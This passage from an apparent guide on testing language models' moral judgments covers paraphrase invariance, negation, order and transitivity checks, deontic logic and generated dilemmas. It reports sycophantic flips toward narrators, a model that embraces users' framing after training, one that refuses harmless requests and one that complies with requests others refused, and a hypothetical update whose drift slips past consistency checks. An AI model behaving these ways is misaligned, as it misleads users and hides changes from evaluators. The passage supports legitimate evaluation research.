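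The second figure is odd because the posts were already in the first person. In one of the published examples, the rewriter did little more than replace the forum's acronym "AITA" with "Am I at fault". But the evaluation prompt also changed. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and offered its labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while the prompt for the retold versions asked for a judgment of an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "At_Fault". These labels aren't equivalent, since a person can be at fault without being an asshole. The 24.3% therefore combines the effect of retelling the story with the effect of changing the prompt and labels. Judging the original posts with the neutral labels as well would have separated the two effects.

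The layout experiment suggests that the format's share could be large, since two changes that added no moral information each flipped more than a fifth of the verdicts. The effect would probably be smaller on the full set of posts, because the experiment used 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and verdicts of that kind were the most stable. This makes the study's claim that layout matters more than any change to the content less secure.

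The 55% also includes classification errors. Two people who sorted a sample of the free-form replies into the five categories agreed on only 66% of them, though they agreed on 89% when they just had to decide whether the reply blamed the narrator. Still, removing the instructions had a real effect, since the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2% across the larger layout sample of 1,200 texts. Without instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice.

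Most of the instability was in cases where the model's verdicts on the original already varied. When a model nearly always gave the same verdict on the original, its predicted chance of flipping on a variant was 15 to 25%, compared with 35 to 55% when its verdicts varied a good deal. Verdicts that blamed no one were especially likely to flip. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and three of the four models blamed no one. When the rewriter replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Flip rates on contested cases will therefore be well above average, and the tester has to measure them on the same cases for both versions of the model, as with the noise floor.

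### A newer study with almost no flips

Madur's May 2026 study seems to contradict this. It tested five newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B), each with reasoning on and with reasoning at its lowest setting. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs in both modes, and Qwen matched on all ten. Madur concludes that current models are much more robust to paraphrase than the earlier literature would have predicted.

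The two studies agree on plain rewording. Madur's ten combinations of model and mode matched on 90 to 100% of pairs, so they flipped on 0 to 10%, with 6 flips in 100 comparisons overall. The other study's 7.5% flip rate for surface edits falls within that range. Its 24.3% rate for point-of-view changes is higher, but Madur didn't test changes of that kind.

Ten pairs are also too few to say much about any one model. A model with a true flip rate of 24.3% would still flip on at most one of ten pairs about 26% of the time. Madur puts the uncertainty on each figure at about 20 percentage points either way.

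Madur also used coarser verdicts, counting only a binary judgment, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models chose among five categories. In the latter study, 42% of the flips from content changes did not alter whether the narrator was blamed. Madur wrote the scenarios, which are short and often based on well-known examples, whereas the Reddit posts were at least 1,000 characters long and described personal quarrels.

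Newer models may also be steadier, but the evidence is mixed. Libert and colleagues tested nine frontier models in September 2026 as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a factory and must decide whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for legal review. Five full paraphrases kept every number and morally relevant fact the same. In the most extreme case, the wording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. That case isn't a guide to the typical effect, but none of the nine models behaved coherently in all three jobs by the researchers' standards, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. A tester can't assume that a model that passes on short questions will also pass on long ones, or when it has to act.

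### Which changes should make no difference

An invariance test assumes that the change is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgment. Hardly anyone would dispute it for a change in punctuation or the weather. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examined a more debatable change by placing short emotional passages, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before unrelated moral questions. To keep the passages irrelevant, they removed stories with a moral and extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties. In one set of questions, they also put the word "Later" between the passage and the dilemma. They still concede that moral irrelevance is subjective and that they could not validate it for every purpose.

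The shifts were large, though GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main experiments, shifted less than the others. On ambiguous dilemmas, adding a passage changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 points on average. In clear-cut cases, an unpleasant passage made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the action that followed ordinary moral rules. But no model's drop was larger than 9 points when compared with a neutral passage, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any passage at all. The passage's mood mattered more in a test of everyday judgments, where Gemma 3 4B was 48 points more likely to answer "wrong" after unpleasant passages than with no passage, and 53 points more likely than after neutral ones. Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the shifts and sometimes increased them.

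A neutral control of this kind is worth copying. If a tester adds a sentence about the farmer's bad morning to the hen question and the verdict flips, a second variant with an equally long sentence about the colour of the barn instead shows whether the mood or the extra text caused the change.

A flip is harder to count as an error when the added text gives the model relevant information, as several of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasive cues do. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" reveals a pattern of behavior, which bears on blame. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is testimony, perhaps from people who know both sides. It increased the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, and a sensible human judge might move in the same direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such changes could be reasonable updates. A narrator's insistence that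 they did nothing wrong is weaker evidence, but it also increased blame, by 1.9 points. Because it is hard to say how far a verdict should move in these cases, it is better to report them separately than to include them in the invariance score.

Point of view falls somewhere in between. A reader may reasonably discount a first-person account because the narrator has an interest in the outcome, whereas a neutral narrator seems to vouch for the facts. The retelling may also make the narrator's intentions less prominent, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge. So even without the change of labels, some of the 24.3% would be defensible. But a model that excuses whoever is telling the story has a fault that a developer would want to know about. The direction of the flips is one way to distinguish reasonable discounting from flattery. Discounting should make the model harsher on first-person narrators,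 while flattery should make it more lenient.

### How often an alarm is real

Cho and colleagues give the best available estimate of how many violations are real faults. They collected 191 consistency relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and applied these to three models in 561,267 test runs. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating the sentiment of a text, and naming the relation between two entities. On average, 18% of the runs violated their relation, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80%. They then examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults.

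False alarms most often came from rewrites that changed the text too much or too little. For instance, one misspelling relation turned "capital" into "apitpul", which left a question about the capital of Chile too garbled to expect a model to answer. Other false alarms arose because the automatic comparison did not recognize two acceptable answers as equivalent.

Repeating a test does not separate real faults from false alarms. When the researchers reran the failing tests until each had run ten times, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time. Among false alarms caused by bad rewriting, the figure was 46%. The higher figure makes sense because a variant with a different meaning will get a different answer no matter how many times it is run. A flip that persists over many runs is therefore good evidence against noise, but it doesn't show that the paraphrase kept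 the original meaning.

The researchers also had correct answers for the original questions, so they could compare the consistency check with an ordinary labeled test:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

In 11% of cases, the labeled test passed but the paraphrase check raised an alarm, typically because the model had failed on the reworded version. The method adds these alarms to what the labeled test finds, although some will have been false. It caught only 27% of the wrong answers and missed the rest because the model's answers to the related questions were still consistent with each other.

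These figures are only a rough guide for moral testing. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old, and the tasks were not moral and mostly had correct answers. The problem of comparing answers nearly disappears with a fixed set of verdicts, as it did for Cho and colleagues in the task with three possible answers. But rewriting errors may well be more common in moral testing, since a small change of emphasis can matter morally without changing the facts.

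False alarms do less harm in detecting drift than the 62% suggests. Terragni recommends rerunning the same relations whenever the model changes and checking whether the failure rate changes. If A and B judge identical variants, a bad paraphrase will often produce a violation in both, so its effect on the difference between their rates largely cancels out. A tester who finds violations on 12% of A's pairs and 19% of B's has a reason to investigate, even if a third of each model's violations are false alarms. The pairs worth reading by hand are those that only B violates.

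### The hen question in five wordings

Suppose the tester puts the five wordings of the hen question to B, which has stopped giving weight to animal suffering. B answers "permissible" almost every time to all five, so the variation due to wording, which was 18 points for A, is close to zero. By the measure of stability, B has improved. But A's answers varied because it was weighing the hens' distress against a small saving and the wording could decide the result, whereas B no longer counts the distress at all.

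De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind accidentally produced a similar pattern in a real model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, they trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels, hoping to improve its moral judgment. The model itself judged which arguments were better. On ambiguous dilemmas, the share of verdicts that flipped when the two options changed places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model also accepted a user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It sided with the narrator from both perspectives about as often as before. Putting four selected examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the flip rate to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29%. A lower flip rate after an update therefore doesn't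 show that the model's judgment is intact, and an unexplained fall deserves as much attention as a rise.

Paraphrases could reveal B's change if it were incomplete. B might still answer "wrong" when the question describes birds that cannot spread their wings, but "permissible" when it mentions only stocking density, while A answered "wrong" to both. The flip rate on questions about animals would then rise between versions. The tester would see this only by including enough such questions and scoring them separately. If one question in 200 is about animals, a rise in their flip rate from 10% to 40% adds just 0.15 points to the overall rate.

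## Checking that judgments fit together logically

A paraphrase check puts one case to the model twice in different words. Other consistency checks compare answers to different questions, such as which of two acts is worse and how each compares with a third. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) seems to be the first general account of how to use such checks on questions whose true answers are unavailable. In one of its examples, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. The forecaster must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the cup without doing so. If the second figure is 40%, at least one of the two is wrong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

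Their rules have the same form as Cho and colleagues' relation for paraphrases, but Fluri and colleagues add a justification. They assume that every question has a true answer, even if nobody knows it, and that the true answers obey the rule. If so, a model whose answers break the rule has got at least one question wrong. They also preferred rules without exceptions, which find fewer faults but ensure that every violation is a real fault. Few moral rules are that strict, and a model could sometimes have a good reason to break most of the relations below.

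### Negation and the order of the options

A model that agrees it is wrong to move the hens into smaller cages should reject the statement that it is not wrong. Almost nobody would dispute this, but testers often use pairs of statements that are not exact negations of each other. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree that he should rob the store and, in a separate prompt, that he should not. Elkins and Chun point out that a model can coherently reject both statements, because an act may be permissible without being required.

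Agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" both counted as acceptance of the action. Negating the statement raised acceptance from 24% to 77% among four small open models and from 25% to 34% among US commercial models, but lowered it from 37% to 21% among Chinese commercial models.

Much of the jump for the small models probably came from the elicitation format. The prompt didn't define what "agree" and "disagree" referred to, so a model might have answered "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery, even when the statement already opposed the robbery. Two annotators read 198 of the replies. Of the 102 that the automatic measure had counted as acceptance, 39 did not endorse the action, and 25 of those opposed it. By the human labels, endorsement across the models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", a much smaller change in the opposite direction.

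Elkins and Chun also report the direction of the error, using a measure equivalent to Huang's bias. Here it is the share of answers that agree with "should" plus the share that agree with "should not", minus one. The small open models averaged −0.54, so they rejected both statements far too often. A negative value on the hen question isn't necessarily a fault, since someone may well think the farmer is free either to move the hens or to leave them. Asking about "wrong" and "not wrong" avoids this ambiguity.

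A model should also give the same answer when two options change places. If it considers crowding the hens worse than overcharging the customers, it should say so whichever option comes first. This doesn't apply when the options are tied. One of the main examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration-camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Her reasons for saving each child are equally strong. A model that had to name one child might always name whichever was listed first. Its answer would then change with the order, but that would not be evidence of moral confusion. Offering "neither is worse" as an answer should prevent most of these false alarms.

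### Rankings that run in a circle

Suppose a model rates crowding the hens as worse than overcharging the customers, and overcharging them as worse than breaking a promise to a supplier. Because "worse than" is transitive, the model should also rate crowding the hens as worse than breaking the promise. If it instead rates breaking the promise as worse, its answers form a cycle. No single scale of wrongness fits all three answers, even if the reason given for each sounds sensible.

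In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models on seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They described each wrong in a one-sentence situation and asked the model to choose the worse of two. The seven situations form 21 pairs, and each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, before any reasoning, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

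They applied three standards:

- **One loose ranking.** A single ranking has to match the model's more likely answer on every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this standard (60%).
- **One firm ranking.** The model also has to give each of those answers with a probability of at least 90%. Eight sets met this standard (13%), six of them from GPT-5.2.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The model may draw on different rankings at different times, provided that none of them contains a circle. Thirteen sets met this standard (22%).

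Random answers would meet even the loose standard only about 0.24% of the time, because 21 pairs can be answered in 2²¹ (2,097,152) ways and only 7! (5,040) of those produce a ranking of the seven items. The models' answers were therefore much more consistent than chance. Some of that consistency may have been easy to achieve, because human raters had judged the situations within a set to differ in severity by up to about one point on a five-point scale.

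Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the circular judgments that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. A changed judgment on one pair is usually enough to change a ranking, so the 87% is less extreme than it sounds. If judgments changed independently, a rate of about 9% per pair would produce it.

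When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clean ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. These averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. A tester should therefore check each set before averaging.

### Like cases and stated principles

If it is wrong to crowd hens to save two cents, it is presumably wrong to crowd ducks for the same saving. Someone could object that ducks and hens differ in a relevant way. It is harder to argue that crowding hens becomes acceptable when the saving falls to one cent, because a smaller saving only weakens the excuse.

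Fluri and colleagues used a rule of this safer kind to test bail decisions. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. These are clearly mistakes, even if we don't know which suspects deserve bail. But the rule can't detect when a model ignores differences between cases. A model that grants bail to everyone never breaks it, and neither does version B, which answers "permissible" whether the saving is one cent or ten.

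Two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each party, also make a pair of like cases. In the study by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the small Gemma model sided with the narrator from both perspectives 45.3% of the time, even before the extra training. In those cases, its judgment of who was right depended on who told the story.

The last relation requires a model's verdicts to agree with the principles it states. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers to a questionnaire about general values with their ratings of particular acts in another. Someone who calls fairness highly relevant to right and wrong should not say that it is "not at all wrong" to copy a classmate's exam answers or take a shortcut to win a marathon. Both models were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but their general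 values conflicted with their ratings of the acts. *Virtue Semantics* describes a similar gap in tests of Llama 3, Gemini and GPT-4, where even the most consistent model's ranking of virtues did not neatly match its choices in simple dilemmas. The models in both studies are now old.

This relation is hard to apply because a general principle seldom settles a case. A model can say that animal suffering matters and still call the smaller cages permissible, because other considerations can outweigh the suffering. To expose a conflict, the tester has to increase the suffering and shrink the saving. If the model's verdict never changes, however great the suffering and however small the saving, then its stated principle has no effect on its judgments. B would fail this test if the update had changed its verdicts but not its stated principles, which Nunes and colleagues' results make plausible.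 B would pass if it also said that animals don't matter, because its principles and verdicts would then agree.

All these questions are best asked in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it just for the sake of consistency. *TrolleyBench* instead follows yes-or-no dilemmas with clarifying and contradictory questions. The four models it covers were only moderately consistent, but this kind of test probably also measures how well a model holds its position under pressure.

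### Whether there has to be a right answer

Fluri and colleagues' argument depends on every question having a true answer. Moral pluralists doubt this for contested cases, because they think several reasonable outlooks can give different verdicts on the hens.

Much of the framework still applies without the assumption that there is a single moral truth. No reasonable outlook makes the farmer's act both wrong and not wrong, so if a model gives both verdicts, they can't both come from the same reasonable outlook. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that one of the verdicts is false.

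A model might also draw on several outlooks on purpose. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments at once. Suppose a model answers from an outlook that condemns the smaller cages 60% of the time and from one that allows them 40% of the time. It will sometimes say "wrong" in one conversation and "not wrong" in the next, and a test that compares single answers will report a contradiction. But the model should still agree with "it is wrong" 60% of the time and with "it is not wrong" 40% of the time, so that the two rates add up to 100%. A tester who wants to allow for pluralism therefore has to compare rates.

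Allowing for pluralism makes a bigger difference to rankings. Suppose a model draws equally often on three outlooks, which rank the wrongs x, y and z from worst to least bad as xyz, yzx and zxy. It will call x worse than y two-thirds of the time, y worse than z two-thirds of the time, and z worse than x two-thirds of the time. Its majority answers run in a circle even though none of the outlooks does. If Pxy is the probability that the model calls x worse than y, any mixture of rankings must satisfy

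Pxy + Pyz − Pxz ≤ 1

Here the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the model passes. With seven options, a model must meet further conditions. Since only 22% of Wasson and colleagues' sets fitted a mixture of rankings, pluralism can't explain most of the irregularities they found.

Other relations depend more on the tester's own moral views. Someone who thinks species matters morally will not treat hens and dogs as like cases, and someone who puts promises first will weigh the same principles differently. Even transitivity has critics. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that, all things considered, A can be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Negation and the order of the options are the safest relations for contested cases.

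### Duties that conflict

Suppose the farmer has promised cheap eggs to a food bank and can keep the promise only by crowding the hens. A model outputs the judgments that he ought to keep his promise and that he ought not to crowd the hens. He can't do both, so the judgments may appear to contradict each other.

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that conflicts like this need not involve any inconsistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2024), the standard view at the time was that a moral code is inconsistent if it could ever make demands that nobody can meet together, so defenders of a code had to rank its rules or add exceptions. Marcus compared rules with sentences. A set of sentences is consistent if all of them could be true together, and she proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there are possible circumstances in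 which people can obey all of them. For example, someone may have promised to return weapons to a person who now intends to hurt innocent people. They can't both keep the promise and prevent the harm, but in other circumstances they could have done both, so the rules are consistent by her definition. Marcus held that the duty they fail to meet remains a duty, so guilt is appropriate even when the conflict isn't their fault.

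In symbols, if OA means "A ought to be done", the contradictory of OA is ¬OA, "it is not the case that A ought to be done". O¬A, "A ought not to be done", is a different claim. Getting from two conflicting duties to a contradiction takes further principles. One argument in *Moral Dilemmas* works as follows:

1. The farmer ought to keep the promise, and he ought to leave the hens alone.
2. Someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
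3. The farmer therefore ought to do both.
4. Nobody ought to do what they cannot do.
5. The farmer can't do both, so it is not the case that he ought to.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other. Some philosophers who believe real dilemmas exist reject step 2, and others reject step 4. Those who deny that real dilemmas exist usually accept both steps and conclude that one duty overrides the other, or that the only duty is to do one thing or the other.

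Another argument relies on two principles: anyone obliged to do something is also obliged to do whatever it requires, and no act is both obligatory and forbidden. Under the first, the farmer's promise would oblige him to crowd the hens, which he is also obliged not to do, and the second rules this out. These principles are harder to give up. E. J. Lemmon, who accepted dilemmas, thought that without the second principle, the logic of duty would consist only of truisms and paradoxes. Marcus nevertheless rejected it in 1996, arguing that real dilemmas show it to be false.

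A consistency test should not depend on how this debate is settled. Elkins and Chun's measure would count a model as incoherent if it agreed with both "should" and "should not", although on Marcus's view the model could be describing a dilemma accurately. The tester can instead ask for one overall verdict, such as whether the farmer would do wrong, all things considered, by crowding the hens, and apply the negation check to the answer. A reply that the farmer will do wrong whatever he chooses should count as coherent.

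### Translating moral answers into logic

In August 2026, Nokhiz and colleagues used modal logic to look for contradictions in free-text moral reasoning. Modal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts in the style of deontology (judging acts by rules), three in the style of utilitarianism (by outcomes) and three in the style of virtue ethics (by character). Three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 replies. Software agents and human annotators turned the replies into formulas and compared the three replies in each group pair by pair.

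In the study by Nokhiz and colleagues, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or 18%, and most combinations of model, scenario and style produced no conflict. The highest contradiction rate they report, 78%, comes from one scenario with the deontological prompts, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. In that scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store.

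The prompts make even the 18% hard to interpret. One prompt about the mother describes lying to her as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling her the truth as putting rigid adherence to a rule above protecting her from harm. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and telling the truth in the second. In a scenario about library funding, one utilitarian prompt says that giving money to small rural branches would produce a surge of benefit, while another says that spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A good utilitarian should respond differently to those two claims. Nokhiz and colleagues describe the prompts as reflecting "slightly different moral tensions", but they treat the resulting disagreements as inconsistency.

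Some of the conflicts they report aren't contradictions either. In the worked example about the mother, the right choice depends on motivations and consequences in one of Llama's replies, and on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues infer that the two conditions must be equivalent, and count a conflict because their meanings differ. But two replies can mention different considerations without contradicting each other. The study also appears to have collected only one reply per prompt, so it has no noise floor.

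Translation into logic could still help with drift, because it can show which claims in a long answer conflict. A tester would need to use prompts about the same act with the same facts, and to translate both versions' replies in the same way. (A logic solver can also filter new dilemmas as a program writes them.) The choice of logic also matters, because a logic in which no act can be both obligatory and forbidden will treat every dilemma of Marcus's kind as an error.

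### How many sets of views pass every check

Even a perfect set of consistency relations leaves most of a model's moral views open. Suppose a tester asks about 50 unrelated yes-or-no issues in ten wordings each. These 500 questions allow 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns of answers. If the model has to give the same answer to all ten wordings of an issue, it can still answer each issue either way, so 2⁵⁰ patterns remain, or about 10¹⁵. All of them get a perfect score, whether the model condemns torture or approves of it.

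Adding the negation of every question doubles the number of questions to 1,000, but 2⁵⁰ patterns still pass, because the answer to each negated question follows from the answer to the original. Reversing the options doesn't reduce that number either; only relations between different issues can. If the tester could show that the 50 issues formed ten groups of five cases that should be judged alike, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns would remain. If the issues are unrelated, all 2⁵⁰ remain. Transitivity reduces the possible answers to Wasson and colleagues' 21 pairs from about two million to 5,040, but a model can still pass with any ranking of the seven wrongs.

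An update can therefore cause consistent drift, in which a model moves from one passing pattern of judgments to another without breaking any relation. B can accept the statement that moving the hens is not wrong and reject the statement that it is wrong, in all ten wordings and in either order. It can rank harm to animals below every other wrong, treat ducks like hens, and answer that only human interests count. Before the update, A may have passed the same tests with the opposite judgments.

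There is reason to expect some consistent drift, though it is hard to say how common it is. Training often teaches something more general than answers to individual questions. The models that Liu and colleagues trained on survey opinions also changed their answers to questions outside the training data, and models fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice gave bad advice about money. A change in a general attitude should affect related verdicts together, as consistent drift requires. If training instead altered each answer separately and at random, the chance that the new set of answers would pass the consistency checks would be negligible.

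### Training that improves only one relation

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, the October 2026 paper by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, shows that an improvement in one score may mean little. The training that halved the small Gemma model's order flips barely changed how often it sided with both narrators (from 45.3% to 44.0%) and made it less accurate on fables. Unlike most moral tests, the fables have an answer key, so the drop in accuracy is a fairly clear loss, although the key allows only one moral for each fable.

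The gain didn't even extend to all reversals of order. When the same trained model judged which of two arguments was better, its answer changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. Fluri and colleagues found something similar when they tried to make GPT-4's forecasts more consistent through prompting. Telling the model to consider each question together with its negation cut serious negation errors from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A good score on one relation is therefore weak evidence about the others, particularly if the developer has trained or prompted the model to do well on that one.

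De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that consistency checks would hide the risk in a model like theirs. This is true of order checks, but presenting each dispute from both sides would have shown that the model was still very inconsistent. That test would not have revealed the loss on the fables or the model's greater willingness to accept the user's framing. The evidence comes from one small model and one training run per configuration, although two variants of the training also reduced order flips without reducing sycophancy.

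### Drift that the checks can catch

Consistency checks work best on incomplete changes. Suppose A answers "wrong" to all ten wordings of the hen question, and an update changes k of those answers. The ten wordings make 45 pairs, and after the update the answers within a pair disagree in k(10 − k) of them.

| Wordings changed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 56% |
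| 7 | 47% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 10 | 0% |

Changing the answer to just one of the ten wordings makes a fifth of the pairs disagree, but the disagreement disappears once all ten answers have changed. A developer who saves copies of the model during training might therefore learn more by checking several of them than by checking only the last. On the way to consistent indifference, B's answers may have changed on some wordings before others, or they may have shifted on all ten at once. In the second case, B would have answered each wording almost at random halfway through, which would have raised the noise floor.

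The checks don't require anyone to decide whether small cages are wrong, and they can also catch damage that has little to do with values. An update might make a model worse at handling "not", or make it favour the first option it is given, and either fault would distort its moral verdicts across many topics. Comparing a model's stated principles with its verdicts can expose training that changed how it judges cases but not what it says it believes.

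In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the training that halved order flips also cut the share of replies to everyday advice questions that hedged or avoided direct advice from 25.5% to 6.2%. A tester who noticed only the fall in order flips, and read some replies to find out why, would probably have seen that the model had become much more willing to give firm verdicts. Scores can also improve for harmless reasons, since more capable models are often more consistent. For example, GPT-4 broke Fluri and colleagues' negation rule far less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A tester can use the score to decide where to look, but has to read the replies to find out what changed.

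Fluri and colleagues make the usual point about software testing that finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none. The limitation is more specific for moral judgments, because more wordings and reversals would make a tester more confident that B has a settled view about the hens but would never show that A had a different one.

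## Generating moral cases without verdicts

A consistency check tests only the subjects its cases cover, and in the running example no case mentioned hens until the tester thought of them. A generated case is a moral case that a program or a language model writes without attaching a verdict. Omitting verdicts removes the slowest part of building a moral test and lets the test include the contested subjects that an anchor set leaves out.

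Most generators fix the elements of each case before asking a model to write the story. They do this because a model asked only for 1,000 moral dilemmas would probably write many versions of the same few.

### From a grid to a set of cases

The simplest way to fix the ingredients is a grid. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, needed dilemmas for a study of whether models can predict their own decisions, and built them from four axes:

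- six moral conflicts, such as truth against harm or justice against mercy
- five relationships to the people affected (stranger, family member, business contact, rival, or someone vulnerable such as a child or patient)
- five domains (medicine, work, law and civic life, home, and technology)
- five complications, such as an uncertain outcome or a choice that nobody can undo

These give 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 750 combinations. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a dilemma that ends in a choice between two actions.

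Some drafts will have an easy way out. If the farmer could ask the supermarket for two cents more per box, he wouldn't have to choose between the hens and his income. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues screened for this with a logic solver, which classified 156 of 185 dilemmas as offering no compromise. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a looser approach, in which a panel of OpenAI models checked whether the two sides of each generated case really conflicted, whether both were comparably defensible and whether the wording favoured either. A drift test needs the checks for conflict and wording but is probably better off without the one for defensibility. A case that is clear-cut for A is still useful if B reverses the verdict, and a model that gives no weight to hens won't rate their side as defensible.

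Repetition is the other common fault. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) gave the generator its earlier dilemmas with each new request and instructed it not to repeat their themes. This works only while the earlier dilemmas fit in the model's context window, so a large set also needs a separate step to remove near-duplicates.

### Pairs drawn from 3,307 values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, replaced the grid with a list of 3,307 values. The list came from Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, who used Claude to read about 308,000 conversations between users and Claude models and name the considerations that seemed to guide each response. The values range from "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, to "filial piety". Three-quarters of them each appeared less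 than 0.04% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 pairs of values at random from a list that allows almost 5.5 million. If every value had the same chance of selection, each appeared in about 91 pairs, however rare it was in real conversations, but any particular pair had only a 2.7% chance of being drawn. If animal welfare was on the list, for example, it very likely appeared in some pairs, but probably not opposite affordable food.

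For each pair of values, a model wrote a user question that could only be answered by trading one value against the other. It then wrote two more versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one side, since a neutral question often lets the answering model avoid taking a position. In one question, the user wants an exciting story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson, which sets responsible creativity against moral instruction. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the questions, because each model tended to write about different topics.

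Three versions of 150,000 questions would make 450,000, but just over 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts. Safety measures blocked many requests about biological and chemical dangers, so the set has too few of those. Many of the questions ask for help with a task, so a tester who wanted verdicts would have to change the prompt to ask for stories about someone's conduct.

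### The disagreement score

Twelve models answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each question and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of seven possible answers, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour), and a second prompt placed every model's response on the scale. Zhang and colleagues did this because models that simply have to name a number tend to do so inconsistently. The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations:

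D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

Suppose four models answer the hen question, and the two values are animal welfare and affordability. On animal welfare they score 5, 5, 1 and 1. The mean is 3 and every score is 2 away from it, so the standard deviation is 2. On affordability they score 3, 4, 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4) ≈ 0.71, so D is 2. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to differ by 3 or more points. After removing near-duplicates, they had 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models.

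D is poor at detecting a single dissenter. If eleven models give the same score and the twelfth is 5 points away, D is 5 × √(11/144) ≈ 1.38, which is below the cutoff. D could therefore miss an updated model that was the only one to stop giving weight to hens' welfare. Zhang and colleagues looked for such outliers separately, by counting responses at least 4 points away from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most, Grok mainly by complying with requests that others refused and Claude by refusing requests that others treated as harmless.

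They also calculated D for pairs of related models, such as Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet. With two models, D is half the difference between their scores. This two-model form suits versions A and B better, but it doesn't account for the noise floor.

### Removing near-duplicates with k-center selection

To find near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then used k-center selection, which looks for a subset of k cases such that no case in the full set is far from its nearest selected neighbour. Finding the best subset is impractical for hundreds of thousands of cases, but a simple procedure gets within a factor of two of the best possible distance:

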